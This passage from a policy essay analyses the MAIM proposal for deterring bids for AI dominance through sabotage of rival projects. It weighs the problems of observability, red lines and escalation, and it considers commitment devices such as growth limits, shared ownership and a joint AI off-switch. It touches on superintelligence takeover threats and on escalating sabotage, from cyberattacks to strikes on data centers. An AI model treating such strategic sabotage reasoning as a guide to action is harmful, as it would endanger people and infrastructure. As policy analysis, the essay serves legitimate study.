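The best-known proposal for deterrence by threatening AI infrastructure is meant to prevent a sudden shift in power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate others through AI. The main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centers. If every state expects this, none should find such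 a bid worthwhile.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as preemption, in which a state disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds. This is deterrence by denial, whereas mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, relies on retaliation after an attack. In the example of the declining town, sabotage that kept the town's chance of winning at 40 percent would keep peace worth at least 30 to the town, so it would not need a full war.

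The rivals first have to notice the project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. Rivals might also miss a breakthrough because it happens too fast to detect, or because it happens in one of many laboratories spread over many sites. Spying can make matters worse, because spies who monitor a project can also steal from it.

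A state could make a disastrous mistake by missing a real bid for dominance or by bombing a country that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Suppose one of a rival's 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and the state's analysts recognize such a bid 90 percent of the time but also flag 10 percent of harmless projects. About two thirds of the projects they flag will then be harmless. Arnold adds that each side may strike early because it expects the other to, which is the gunslingers' problem again.

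Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the uncertainty by tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but Hendrycks and Khoja don't show that states could see well enough for MAIM to work, particularly before those states agree to inspections.

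A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, a step that the rival knows will trigger the sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for clear red lines that states have communicated and that others can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one such line, the point at which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. They report David Abecassis's objection that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states choose an earlier line if necessary.

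They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. But an attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognize, whereas a laboratory could go from automating 90 percent of its research to automating all of it without anyone outside noticing.

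The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter states even if everyone understands what would trigger it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a state may as well try. With a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage and a prize worth 100, an attempt is worthwhile if it costs less than 10.

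This objection is strongest if the saboteur only erases a model. If the saboteur destroys data centers, the targeted state also loses equipment it could have used for something else. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. But destroying data centers is the option most likely to start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that this would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that sabotage has typically occurred in wartime. The 2026 attacks on data centers also happened during a war.

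One strike might not be enough, since Yandex restored most of its services within about a month and improved its backups. MAIM also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but not so secure that rival states can't watch and sabotage the work.

Another difficulty, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". The paper also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will change what a project needs. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it would hold for some years, until states could reach a verifiable agreement.

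MAIM would be less useful to the town because it targets a sudden leap, and the company can become dominant by growing steadily for decades without crossing any obvious threshold. The town would have to pick an arbitrary limit, such as the company owning twice as much as the town, and threaten to sabotage the factories of a company that had broken no law.

### Arrangements that could make waiting safer

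The company could gain by binding itself to a deal. In the example of the declining town, it expects 45 from war but would keep 70 if it could commit to giving the town 30. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit or transfer some of its new strength to avoid an attack. For this reason, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

A verified limit on growth would directly address the cause of the shift. If the company and the town both start with 100 units and grow at 20 and 15 percent, the company could make them equal again after the first year by handing over 2.5 units. Most owners would probably accept such payments to avoid a war that destroyed a quarter of everything. A growth maximizer would accept them only if it expected war to reduce its growth more than the payments would, and it would have a strong motive to hide factories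 from the inspectors.

Limits on weapons may be easier to accept because they don't restrict growth. They are also easier to break, since a company with ten times as many factories can rearm ten times as fast. The effect of a limit also depends on its design. In the missile example, cutting both arsenals from 400 to 100 would make war more likely, while banning the weapons best at destroying other weapons would lower *f* and make both sides safer. Interceptors are a harder case because they save lives but, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out in work on defensive weapons, they also limit the possibility of retaliation.

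Shared ownership would give the town part of the company's growth. If the town held 30 percent of the company's shares and had nothing else at stake, the shares would be worth the 30 units it needs. But if the company controls the factories and no court can overrule it, it could refuse to honor the shares. The town would be safer with machines on its own land, or with a veto that the company cannot remove. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a joint off-switch for AI projects, which would give each side such a veto as long as nobody could build a project without the switch. They mention shared ownership only in passing, as a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European governments fund together.

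Owning part of the company would also weaken the town's threat to destroy it. With a 30 percent stake, the town would lose $30 million for every $100 million worth of factories it wrecked. The stake may still be worth having if it makes an attack unnecessary.

A third party could enforce a deal between the company and the town. Suppose the company promises the town 35, the town would get 10 if nobody enforced the promise, and it would expect 30 from war. The town should then prefer the promise to war if it thinks the third party is more than 80 percent likely to enforce it. Besides resisting the temptation to join the company, the third party has to stay stronger than the company for as long as the deal lasts, which is hard if the company is growing faster than everyone else.

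In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a guarantor that stops a war only after it has begun makes war more likely if both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, because the attacker avoids a long fight. If the main danger is fear of surprise attack, the same guarantor can make war less likely, because a surprise attack would be less disastrous for the victim. Such intervention helps most when a first strike brings a lasting advantage, and least when the victim can soon hit back.

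Mutual dependence needs no outside enforcer, but it lasts only while neither side can manage alone. Monteiro and Debs note the argument that trade may reinforce peace only when states do not fear being cut off by their partners. If the company buys its magnets from the town but is building its own refinery, the town can foresee when it will lose its leverage, which gives it a reason to make its demands, or attack the refinery, before then. The company could remove that reason by leaving the refinery unfinished and letting the town's inspectors check, but it would then remain vulnerable to an embargo.
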